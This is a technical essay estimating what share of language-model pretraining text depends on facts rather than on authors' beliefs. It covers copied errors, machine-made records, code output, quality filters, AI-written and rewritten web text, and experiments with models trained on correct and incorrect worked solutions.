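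The most common answer can be much less accurate when sources share errors, as the flight data show. On average, about a dozen sites gave a value for each detail of a flight. If a dozen sites were each independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority would be wrong on only about 1% of the details. Li, Dong and colleagues found that the most common value was wrong on 13.6%.

Copying caused much of this. Five groups of flight sites appeared to share their data, including a group of five sites that was 71% accurate and a group of four that was 53% accurate. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, the most common value was wrong on 7.3% of the details. The same step made less difference to the stock data, mainly because the largest group of copies came from a fairly accurate supplier. The error rate there fell from 9.2% to 7.7%.

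By a rough calculation, about a third of the errors in the flight data matched the most common value. That value was wrong for 13.6% of flight details. If about half the sites gave it in those cases, these shared errors make up about 7% of all values, while about 20% of all values were wrong.

Prose writers also copy, though less mechanically than websites that draw on the same database. Porlezza and colleagues cite German research which found that about 90% of the news from agencies was correct. Newspapers reprinted the errors in the rest without correcting them, so one mistake at an agency became many in the press. Other newspaper errors, such as a misquoted remark at a council meeting, may appear only once.

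Large-scale methods are poor at finding errors that many sources share. Semnani and colleagues look for contradictions, so they would miss a wrong date that every Wikipedia article repeats. Dong and colleagues treat agreement between sources as evidence of truth, and they did not try to detect copying across billions of pages, so a popular myth could raise the scores of the sites that repeat it. Audits in which people cited in news stories check those stories avoid this problem, but they rarely cover claims that become myths.

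The truth can still be recoverable when most sources are wrong. On the stock and flight data, methods that go beyond a simple majority vote, such as giving more weight to reliable sites, found the correct value for about 96% of items on average. They could also do worse than a simple vote if they misidentified which sites were reliable or which were copies. A language model that marks sources as reliable or unreliable could likewise do better or worse than a majority vote, depending on how accurately it marks them.

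For web text in general, it seems reasonable to assume that between a tenth and a third of false claims agree with the most common answer in the corpus. The upper figure comes from the flight data, and the lower one allows for the many errors that appear on only one page. If between 2% and 10% of claims are false, then roughly 2 to 33 claims in every thousand are false but agree with the most common answer.

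## Text that facts shape whatever the author believes

An instrument's reading is recorded whatever anyone believes, whereas people write down a shared error because they believe it. Training on enough text like instrument readings would reward a model for predictions that reflect facts people get wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how much web text is like this. Researchers have published the shares of some broad kinds of text, which set upper limits, but the fractions of them counted below are judgements. A token counts only if the person responsible for the text was wrong about the fact, or had no opinion about it, when it was written.

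### Records that machines make

Suppose a river gauge sends the water level to a website every 15 minutes, and the entry for 3 a.m. is 2.41 metres. The person who runs the site was asleep and had no belief about the level, but the entry would have been 2.51 if the river had been ten centimetres higher, so it passes the counterfactual test.

Even in structured data, the obvious place to look for such records, much of the text depends on what its authors believe. Wettig and colleagues put 2.1% of the crawled text they sorted in this format. Their examples are tables, datasheets, film databases, glossaries, dictionaries and files in data formats such as JSON and CSV. A glossary entry gives what its author thinks a word means. A film database lists the cast as contributors typed it in, so if they all misremember who played a part, the database will be wrong too. *Essential-Web v1.0* has a page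 type called "machine-generated", but its examples are garbled text and the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, neither of which records facts.

Only some tables of sports results and prices are shaped by facts regardless of what the author believes. An electronic timing system records a sprinter's 10.03 seconds without anyone's judgement, whereas a football score usually comes from a person who watched the match. A share price results from thousands of trades that the owner of a finance site knows nothing about. But the staff of an online shop choose the price of a kettle, and listing it on the page helps make it the actual price.

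If between a tenth and a third of structured data comes from instruments, stock exchanges and similar sources, machine-made records account for 0.2% to 0.7% of crawled text. Much of a table is column headings, units and separators, and the time of each reading can be predicted from the one before. Perhaps a quarter to a half of the tokens in these records are values that nobody had in mind, or 0.05% to 0.35% of crawled text.

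Software also adds small records to ordinary pages, such as view counts and comment times. Commenters rarely know the exact minute or how many people have viewed the page, so these numbers don't depend on what they believe. The date is excluded because commenters already know it. If the remaining numbers make up three tokens in every thousand on a tenth to a third of pages, they add 0.03% to 0.1% of all tokens.

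Corpus builders tend to remove pages that consist mostly of numbers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes dropping PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, as well as web pages with too few letters. The filters for *Essential-Web v1.0* reject pages on which more than 60% of the words contain no letters, unless a classifier scores the page as likely to be mathematics or code. These rules are meant to remove junk, but they probably remove a larger share of instrument records than of almost any other useful text.

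### Code and mathematics in current training mixtures

Developers add extra code and mathematics to crawled text. Both seem likely to contain facts that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs. Olmo 3's main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are web pages and 13.6% are academic PDFs. Code from GitHub makes up 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, research papers with their original mathematical notation 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. Ettinger and colleagues give no separate share for tables.

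This is much more code and mathematics than they started with. Code made up only 1.5% of the pool they drew the mix from, and mathematical web pages 0.4%. They raised these shares partly by repeating documents, using code about three times on average and the mathematical pages about four and a half times. *Essential-Web v1.0* likewise puts mathematics at under 0.5% of Common Crawl.

Other recent mixtures vary a good deal. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the shares for two other open models, SmolLM3 and Marin. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives token counts for a pool that has a much larger code component and totals 23 trillion tokens, including repeats.

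| Model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| SmolLM3 | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| German–English model | about 15% | about 6% |

Hardly any of the code data is program output. Olmo 3's code comes from Stack-Edu, whose contents *SmolLM2* (2025) lists by language. The list has 42.1 billion tokens of Java, 21.8 billion of Python and smaller amounts of 13 others, with no category for logs or data files. The closest categories are Markdown (14.0 billion tokens), a documentation format in which people sometimes paste sample output, and SQL (9.6 billion), a database language whose files can include rows of data.

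Stack-Edu is selected from a larger collection whose builders deliberately removed machine-generated text. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), they deleted files with a notice such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines, files of more than 100,000 lines, and JSON files of more than 512 lines. They also removed bot comments from discussions about code.

Notebooks are the main exception in the larger collection. In a notebook, a programmer writes a block of code, runs it and sees the output underneath. The builders kept 4.6 million notebooks in a form that includes outputs, though where they merged several blocks of code they kept only the last output. Another 580,000 notebooks came without any. Many programmers also clear the outputs or never run the code. *Notably Inaccessible* (2023) found no outputs in 57% of about 92,000 Python notebooks. (The true figure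 may be lower. All the other notebooks contained at least one image, so the 57% may include some whose output was only text.)

People write most of the rest, and what they write depends on what they believe. If a programmer thinks a function rounds to the nearest whole number when it rounds down, the code will contain that mistake. Often the program then gives a wrong result, and the programmer finds out why and fixes the code before publishing it. The function's behavior shaped the published version only by correcting the programmer's belief, so the code still fails the strict test.

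If outputs make up at most 1% of code tokens, they are no more than 0.07% of a mix like Olmo 3's. Crawled pages also contain some output, mostly error messages that people pasted when asking for help. Q&A forums, customer support and documentation make up 2.2% of crawled text. If 1% to 5% of that text is output, and half of the output was new to the person who pasted it, this new output makes up 0.01% to 0.06% of crawled tokens.

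### Computations and proofs

The counterfactual test needs adjusting for mathematics, because 17 × 24 could not have been anything but 408. We can still imagine someone who knows what the author believes but hasn't done the sum, and ask whether the right answer would help this person predict the text. It wouldn't help if the author did the sum by hand, because an author who got 398 will write 398. It would help if the author pasted the result from a calculator without having any idea what it would be. (A predictor with unlimited computing power would gain nothing in either case, since it could do the sum itself. Real models have limited computing power, so they can gain.)

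Execution traces are the clearest example of such text. A trace records the values of a program's variables as each line runs. Suppose a programmer expects a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to 10, giving 55, but the loop stops one step early. The trace will show 45, so a prediction based on what the programmer expected would be wrong. *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained on traces of Python programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) calls it the first open-weights model trained on such traces at large scale, and reports that the traces came from more than 120 million functions.

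Traces are still a tiny part of most training data. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a collection of code paired with traces that totals 7.4 billion tokens. Its developers ran each file three times and discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or differed between runs. The collection, including the code, would make up about 0.12% of a mix the size of Olmo 3's.

A formal proof is one that a computer program can check step by step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Olmo 3, lists 11.8 billion tokens under the label "math proofs code", or 0.3% of the 3.9 trillion in its mix. Formal proofs make up at most that share, and the part that passes the strict test must be smaller. A person who writes a formal proof and fixes it whenever the checker rejects a step is in the same position as the programmer with the rounding mistake, so only steps that a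 program found by itself would pass.

Most other mathematical text consists of lessons, exercises and forum answers, whose authors normally work out the results or look them up. Even if 5% of the tokens in mathematical text came from pasted results and machine-made tables, such as lists of prime numbers, this material would make up at most 0.03% of crawled text and 0.17% of a mix like Olmo 3's.

Language models now write some of the training data. In a later stage of Olmo 3's training, which used 100 billion tokens, about 58% of the tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. If the model that wrote a text had a fact wrong, the text will usually have it wrong too, as can happen when people write.

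In one dataset from the same stage, however, a program generated problems, language models wrote solutions, and another program removed the solutions with wrong answers. If the right answer to a problem had been different, different solutions would have remained, whatever the models wrote. But this dataset supplied only 0.16% of the stage's tokens.

### Corrections and later outcomes

A climber's blog post might begin "We should reach the summit on Friday" and end with an update that a storm forced the group back on Thursday. The update fails the strict test because the climber knows about the storm when writing it. It passes a looser test that holds fixed only the belief expressed at the top of the page, because the update would have been different without the storm. As with the weather diary, the looser test is closer to a language model's position.

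Newspaper corrections are too rare to matter. In the American survey that Slate reported, about half of the stories contained an error and newspapers corrected about 2% of those, so roughly one story in a hundred got a correction. If a correction takes 30 words in a 400-word story, corrections make up about 0.07% of news text and less than 0.01% of crawled text.

Discussions and research papers probably contain more of this text. Someone in a forum suggests that a router is faulty, and three posts later its owner reports that the cable was loose. A paper states a hypothesis and then gives a result that contradicts it. Comment sections, Q&A forums and academic writing make up about 12% of crawled text. If 0.1% to 0.5% of their tokens settle a question that was answered wrongly or left open earlier on the page, these sources add 0.01% to 0.06% of crawled text to the total.

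Much ordinary news, such as match reports, would also qualify if we held fixed only what reporters believed before the event. Using the ranges from earlier sections, news could then add up to about 1% of crawled tokens, more than everything else in this section combined. But the reporter knows the score when writing the story, and the earlier text on the page usually doesn't state a mistaken belief about it. A model could therefore predict the story just as well by predicting what the reporter came to believe.

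### Quoted claims and the evidence against them

Suppose a fact-checking article quotes a politician saying that unemployment doubled, then gives official figures showing that it fell. Knowing what the fact-checker believed would help predict the figures, but knowing what the politician believed would not. The figures therefore qualify only if the belief we hold fixed is the politician's, which appears earlier on the page, as with the climber's update.

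The truth also affects whether such an article exists. If unemployment really had doubled, the fact-checker would probably have written about something else. A model that has learned that a quoted claim is false can therefore give a higher probability to "but" or "however" as the next word.

There is no good count of these passages either. News articles, nonfiction writing and comment sections make up about 24% of crawled text. If between 1% and 5% of those pages rebut a claim, and the evidence and verdict take up 2% of the tokens on such a page, these passages make up about 0.005% to 0.02% of crawled text.

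### The person who publishes the record

The river gauge's online reading is 2.41 because of the level of the river, not because of anyone's beliefs. Someone decided to put the readings online and could have altered them first, but the decision to publish explains only why there is a number on the page.

Selective publication and tampering weaken the link by an amount we can calculate. For the thermometer with eight equally likely readings, knowing the temperature saves three bits per reading. If the owner publishes only the four highest readings, knowing the temperature saves two bits on each published reading. If the owner publishes everything but replaces one reading in ten with a random choice from the eight, it saves about 2.3 bits on average. It saves nothing only if the published numbers don't depend on the temperature, for example because the owner invented them.

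The objection is stronger when the owner has read every entry. The owner then believes whatever the thermometer showed, and anyone who knew this belief could predict the digits without knowing the temperature, so such records don't belong in the strict count. People probably read short tables before publishing them, which is one reason to take the low end of the range for tables seriously. But hardly anyone reads thousands of rows before uploading a file, and when a website updates automatically, nobody reads the numbers first.

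### The strict count

The table gives shares of crawled text. The right-hand column shows the share we would add if we held fixed only the belief that appears earlier on the page.

| Source of the tokens | Strict count | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made tables and logs | 0.05–0.35% | none |
| Times and view counts on ordinary pages | 0.03–0.1% | none |
| Pasted program output | 0.01–0.06% | none |
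| Computed results in mathematics | up to 0.03% | none |
| Corrections and later outcomes | none | 0.01–0.06% |
| Evidence against quoted claims | none | 0.005–0.02% |
| Total | about 0.1–0.5% | about 0.02–0.08% |

Between one and five tokens in a thousand therefore pass the strict test. Most of the uncertainty comes from guessing how much structured data machines produce. In a mix like Olmo 3's, code output and computed mathematics could make up as much as 0.24% of all tokens, compared with at most 0.09% of crawled text, but the rules against pages full of numbers would cancel some of that gain.

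## An estimate for crawled and for filtered text

Multiplying three of the earlier estimates gives a figure for a whole corpus. Let a be the share of tokens in factual text, v the share of those that are fact tokens the page has not already supplied, and e the error rate. Then

truth-linked share ≈ a × v

share that states a falsehood ≈ a × v × e

The truth-linked share includes tokens that state a falsehood, because knowing the fact helps on average, even though it misleads on those tokens.

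Suppose half of all tokens are in factual text, 7% of those are fact tokens, and 5% of claims are false. Then 3.5% of all tokens are truth-linked (about one in 29), and 0.175% state a falsehood (about one in 570). A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain 350 billion truth-linked tokens, of which 17.5 billion would state falsehoods.

The formula can't give the belief-independent share, because it ignores how a fact reached the page. The separate count for crawled text came to between 0.1% and 0.5% of tokens, so there are roughly 7 to 35 truth-linked tokens for each belief-independent one. (Adding the two shares together would count some instrument readings twice.)

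### How wide the range is

The table repeats the calculation with the ranges from earlier sections.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in factual text (a) | 36% | 50% | 67% |
| Fact tokens within it (v) | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Truth-linked share | 1.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Share that states a falsehood | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.94% |
| Belief-independent share, strict count | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

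The low and high columns apply only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. When we vary one input at a time and hold the others at their middle values, the density of fact tokens has the largest effect on the truth-linked share, which ranges from 2% to 7%. Varying the share of factual text gives a narrower range, from 2.5% to 4.7%. For falsehoods, the error rate matters most, with results from 0.07% to 0.35%, and the density of fact tokens matters almost as much.

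A newer count of facts in Wikipedia suggests the density may be towards the low end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles in FineWiki, a version of English Wikipedia. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on synthetic text, puts English FineWiki at about nine billion tokens, so there is about one fact for every 29 tokens. At three to five tokens per value, fact tokens would make up 10% to 17% of the text, compared with 14% to 40% in the counts by Feldman and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues also count facts whose value is a whole clause, so three to five tokens may be too few.

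The truth contradicts common opinion for only some of the false tokens. If between a tenth and a third of false claims agree with the most common answer in the corpus, the middle estimate gives two to six such tokens per ten thousand. Belief-independent tokens are probably several times as common, but most of them are things like river levels and view counts, about which there is no popular opinion.

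### The estimate in bits

To turn shares of tokens into shares of the loss, we need the number of bits a fact saves and the average loss per token. Wettig and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens of their crawled corpus. The model's perplexity on other text from the same corpus was 12.1, which is an average loss of 3.6 bits per token.

Knowing Darwin's year of birth saved six bits in the earlier example. The saving per token is smaller for longer values. Knowing a full date might save 15 bits, but some vocabularies split the date into five tokens, so the saving is three bits per token. If knowing the fact saves three to six bits on each truth-linked token, then under the middle estimate the saving across the whole corpus is 0.11 to 0.21 bits per token, or about 3% to 6% of the loss.

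Mistakes by authors reduce this saving only slightly. Suppose there are 64 possible years, and authors give the right one 95% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the other 63. A predictor that is given the right year and the error rate has a loss of 0.07 bits when the author is right and 10.3 bits when they are wrong. Its average loss is 0.59 bits, so it still saves 5.4 of the six bits. With an error rate of 10%, it would save 4.9 bits.

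The database experiments by Feldman and colleagues provide a rough check on the estimate of 3% to 6%. Letting small models look facts up reduced their loss on Simple English Wikipedia by 7% to 11%. Educational web pages are only about a quarter as dense in facts as Wikipedia, so a similar database might reduce loss on the web by 2% to 3%. We would expect this figure to be somewhat below the estimate, because those models had already memorised some of the facts.

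Fact tokens could account for a much larger share of the loss only if they were implausibly hard to predict. If the loss on each fact token were five times that on other tokens, as in one of the earlier illustrations, it would be almost 16 bits for this model. That is the loss from guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 entries in its vocabulary.

### If facts and errors are uneven

Multiplying a by v is exact if v is the average over all the factual text in the corpus. But the estimate of v comes from educational web pages, where about three quarters of the factual text is in the mainly factual formats, compared with only about half in crawled text. The rest of the factual text in crawled pages is mostly in blogs, product pages and comments, whose factual sentences may contain fewer names and dates.

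If the density is 8% in mainly factual formats and 4% in the others, it still averages 7% on educational pages. But the truth-linked share of crawled text falls from 3.6% to 3.1%, using the midpoint for the share of factual text in each group. Assuming an even density therefore affects the estimate, but less than the uncertainty about the density itself does.

Error rates probably differ between formats too. If 3% of claims are false in mainly factual formats and 8% are false in other formats, then 0.14% of all tokens state a falsehood. Multiplying the overall averages would give 0.17%, which is too high because the less reliable formats also contain fewer fact tokens.

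The formula can also overstate falsehoods if the error rate is measured per sentence. "Charles Darwin was an English naturalist who was born in Shrewsbury in 1808" is a false sentence with four fact tokens, but only the year is wrong. An error rate per atomic fact avoids most of this problem, which is one reason to prefer the lower rates for news.

Clustering errors on certain pages leaves the number of false tokens unchanged but affects how well a model can predict them. Suppose a tenth of pages get 32% of their facts wrong and the rest get 2% wrong, keeping the overall rate at 5%. A predictor that could recognise the unreliable pages from the start would save an average of 0.07 bits per fact token, compared with one that used the 5% rate for every page. Since only 3.5% of tokens are fact tokens, this comes to about 0.0024 bits per token in the corpus, or less than 0.1% of the loss.

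Burns's argument relies on this kind of saving. It is small compared with the saving from knowing the facts themselves, but would still total 24 billion bits over ten trillion tokens.

### What quality filters change

After basic cleaning, developers usually score each page for quality and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two such filters, each of which kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens in their corpus.

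The FineWeb-Edu filter is a model with 110 million parameters that predicts how educational a much larger model would rate a page. The DCLM filter scores pages by their single words and pairs of words, and gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table uses Wettig and colleagues' shares for each format and the three groups from earlier. For the truth-linked and false tokens, it uses the uneven densities and error rates just described.

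| | Crawled text | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly factual formats | 35% | 63% | 40% |
| Mixed formats | 60% | 35% | 53% |
| Mostly not factual formats | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Tokens in factual text | 36–67% | 46–75% | 37–67% |
| Truth-linked share | 3.1% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Share that states a falsehood | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.14% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter raises knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2% of tokens and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%, and it lowers product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%. As a result, the truth-linked share rises by more than a third.

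The DCLM filter also favours knowledge articles and academic writing, though less strongly, and it cuts the share of product pages to 2.8%. But it raises the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4% and of creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%, and it removes more than half of the news. These shifts almost cancel out, so the truth-linked share hardly changes.

Under these assumptions, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowers the error rate among fact tokens from 4.7% to 3.7%, only because it keeps more of the reliable formats. But it slightly raises the share of all tokens that state a falsehood, because fact tokens make up more of the remaining text.

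Neither filter checks whether a page is accurate. The larger model behind the FineWeb-Edu ratings may have given lower scores to some pages because of errors it detected, but the small model trained to predict those scores can store few of the facts needed to do the same. A clear, well-organised lesson that gives the wrong date for a battle would probably pass the FineWeb-Edu filter. Changing one digit in a date would also hardly affect the DCLM filter's score, which depends on how much the page resembles a conversation with GPT-4.

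The filters could still affect accuracy indirectly. Wettig and colleagues say their categories don't capture factual errors, and that scoring individual pages might capture them better. Careful writers may also produce text that is both more educational and more accurate. But the FineWeb-Edu filter more than doubles the share of text about health, from 6.5% to 14.3%, and raises the share about religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. Popular misconceptions are common in text about health, and many claims in text about religion are hard to check. Nobody seems to have fact-checked samples of claims from the same corpus before and after filtering.

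Format is a better basis for this estimate with the FineWeb-Edu filter than with the DCLM filter. Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mixture of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each topic and format. This recovered 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit on a set of benchmarks, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. More of the DCLM filter's benefit apparently comes from choosing between pages of the same kind, so the table may miss much of its effect.

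We can check the FineWeb-Edu estimate more directly, because Feldman and colleagues counted values in text chosen by this kind of filter. Their count implies that 7% to 11% of the tokens in that text are fact tokens. If a quarter to a half of those repeat or follow from something earlier in the document, about 3% to 8% of the text is truth-linked. This calculation doesn't need an estimate of *a*. Scaling the result down by the ratio in the table gives about 2.5% to 6% for crawled text. This range is narrower and probably better than 1.4% to 9.4%, though it depends on the guess that mixed formats are half as dense in facts.

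The belief-independent share is unlikely to grow in the same way. The FineWeb-Edu filter raises the share of structured data from 2.1% to 2.8%, but it seems more likely to keep a glossary than a river gauge's log.

### Web pages that models write

The calculation so far has treated the author of each page as a person, but language models now write or edit a sizeable part of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of pages in an August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 crawls. To correct for the software's mistakes, they estimated how often it wrongly flagged human writing, using pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and how much AI writing it missed, using texts of known origin.

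The share varies a good deal. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but around 6% on .edu and .gov. Sites that few important sites link to had the highest share, at 27.5%, and the few hundred most central sites had the lowest, at 11.6%.

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran an open version of the same company's detector on 490,000 English-language pages. Its *Weekly Roundup* puts the share with signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing at one in ten for July 2026, less than a third of the figure that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages a month later.

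Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of those captured. Excluding the shorter pages would raise Pew's figure only to about 17%, even if none of them contained AI text. The correction for AI text that the detector misses may explain some of the rest. Pew also ran the detector on each page's full text, including menus and other standard text that could hide a short AI-written passage. A safe estimate seems to be that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain some AI writing.

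The figures for new pages are higher and agree better. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew found signs of AI writing on 35% of the pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that roughly half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counted only English-language articles and listicles of at least 100 words, which are probably the pages that people most often ask a model to write.

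A training corpus can contain a much smaller share of AI text than the latest crawl, because developers often combine crawls from many years and the older ones contain almost none. Going by the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, about 2% of pages contained AI text in February 2023 and about 11% in January 2025. These figures are shares of pages, not tokens, and on some of those pages a model only edited what a person had written.

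It is still unclear whether AI writing has made the web less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each site in a sample, and paid 50 people to look for evidence. In months when more of the new sites contained AI text, the checkers did not refute a significantly larger share of claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). But The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that the checks covered only about 250 sites. Over 33 months, that is seven or eight sites a month, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

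Dolezal and colleagues also found that the average similarity in meaning between two AI-written sites was 33% higher than between two sites without AI text. If models repeat the same claims in the same form, AI text could increase the proportion of errors that appear on many pages, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

### Training text that models rewrite

Developers also use models to rewrite web pages for training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite a page either in clearer, denser prose or as questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Wang and Renda (2026) call such rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora.

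*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages. The training mix had 20 trillion tokens, so models wrote about 40% of it if all the synthetic text was used once. The report doesn't give the actual share. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes 2.1 trillion new tokens that a model produced from web pages of fairly high quality, using five different prompts.

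Other reports give less information for an estimate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives only a combined share for filtered and synthetic web text, about 49% of the tokens in the main phase of training and 38% in the later phase. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a training set that repeats synthetic and top-quality web text several times and leaves out medium-quality pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites experiments with more than 1,000 models in which a mix of about 30% synthetic text made training substantially faster.

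Rewriting adds a step to the route from the fact to the text:

F → B → T → T′

Here T is the original page and T′ is the rewritten one. A model that rewrites a page about Darwin has only the page and no access to the parish register, so if the page has the wrong year, the rewrite usually will too. Each step can lose information about the fact but can't add any. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the original text carried 0.71 bits of information about the answer. If a model copies the answer but accidentally reverses it 2% of the time, the rewritten text carries 0.64 bits.

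A real rewriter has also learned from text beyond the page, so it may detect that a wrong year conflicts with most other pages and correct it. But it has no such clue when most pages share the mistake, and it might "correct" a rare page that is right. In the extreme case, a rewriter would replace every unusual answer with the common one. If 5% of claims were false and between a tenth and a third of those matched the common answer, the error rate from these mistakes would fall to between 0.5% and 1.7%. The text would look more accurate, but all the remaining errors would agree with common opinion, and no passage would remain in which an author contradicted that opinion with the true answer.

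Rewriting also drops facts. Wang and colleagues found that two common rewriting methods kept 73% and 77% of the facts in Wikipedia articles. For articles with at least 100 facts, they kept 61% and 67%. The methods often dropped minor people and places, table rows and exact dates, sometimes keeping only the year. Many of these are rarely discussed facts for which common opinion is a poor guide, so losing them removes some of the text that could reward a model for working out the truth.

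Their own method extracts the facts before rewriting and preserves 85% of them. It checks each fact against the article and discards any that the article doesn't support, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the article itself.

Some methods also repeat each source many times. The corpus in *It's All Training* has almost 80 billion tokens, most of them derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its developers multiplied each seed passage a hundredfold, using different questions and styles. A wrong date in one passage could therefore appear in about 100 training examples.

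Models can nevertheless benefit from rewritten text that contains no new facts. Wang and Renda trained models on rewrites of their own training data, produced by a model of the same size. At every size up to three billion parameters, these models did better than the best model trained on the original text alone. The rewriting model was trained only on the same data, so the gain must have come from the form of the text, its variety or the extra training.

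Some AI-written text includes facts from outside the model's training data. A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot to write a page about this week's menu supplies the facts, and the page depends on the owner's beliefs much as if the owner had written it. Many of the pages that Visokay and colleagues flagged are probably like this, since small businesses are common among the less connected sites. A model can also add new facts by running a program and pasting the result, or by looking something up before writing.

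Suppose 30% of a training mix is rewritten text and a tenth of the rest comes from models that nobody supplied with new facts. People then wrote, or supplied the facts for, the remaining 63% of tokens. If facts are equally dense throughout, the truth-linked share stays at 3.5%, but more than a third of the truth-linked tokens only repeat claims from older text. Developers mostly choose prose to rewrite, so model-written text probably adds few new instrument readings. If it adds none, the belief-independent share falls from 0.1–0.5% to 0.06–0.3%.

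## Whether models learn the truth when their text disagrees

In the middle estimate, about one token in 29 of crawled text is truth-linked and about one in 400 is belief-independent. Whether such small shares are enough for models to learn the truth depends on what they learn from text that contradicts itself. They may learn the truth from fairly little evidence, because true statements, unlike most false ones, are consistent with each other. Or they may learn whatever is frequent and consistent, which is usually true only because most text is true.

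The two views predict the same answers to most questions. Their predictions differ when a falsehood is common or follows a regular pattern, and researchers can create training text with either kind of falsehood.

### The same problem solved correctly and incorrectly

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format. For example, the correct solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and the incorrect one to 2x + 11. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

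The usual test compares the correct solution with one incorrect solution and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This pairwise score is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, about the average here, and the model has not learned to predict which one goes with which problem. If it only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, it gives the correct solution 50% probability and each error about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the errors together have a probability of 50%.

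Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program behind the corpus could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible errors)

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Pairwise score, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
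| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. That is nine points above the 50% it would assign if it only copied the frequencies in its training text. The pairwise score is 37 points above 50%, which makes the effect look about four times as large. Training on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave almost the same share (59.4%).

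Small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares for the correct solution don't mean that they favoured errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on a related corpus without errors, the correct solution's share was only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million.

The nine-point advantage is real, but it slightly raises the training loss. Half the solutions in the corpus are wrong, so the best predictor would give correct solutions half the probability. A model that gives them 59% has a loss of about 1.02 bits on the choice between correct and incorrect, compared with one bit for the best predictor. The advantage must therefore come from what is easier for these models to learn.

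The preference for correct answers also persisted at a much higher error rate than the web's. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. If this carries over to ordinary text, independent errors in a few percent of claims should do little to stop a model from learning the right answers.

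### One consistent false rule

When the errors followed a single false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its share was 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. For problems with solutions of equal length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

The false rule gives only one wrong answer per problem, so the pairwise score is fair here. Krestnikov tested what happens when the false rule is more common than the correct one. The smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

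This experiment approximates the conditions of a popular myth, and the models followed the majority. This suggests that a model learns little about whether a myth is true from the number of pages that mention it, unless most of those pages correct it.

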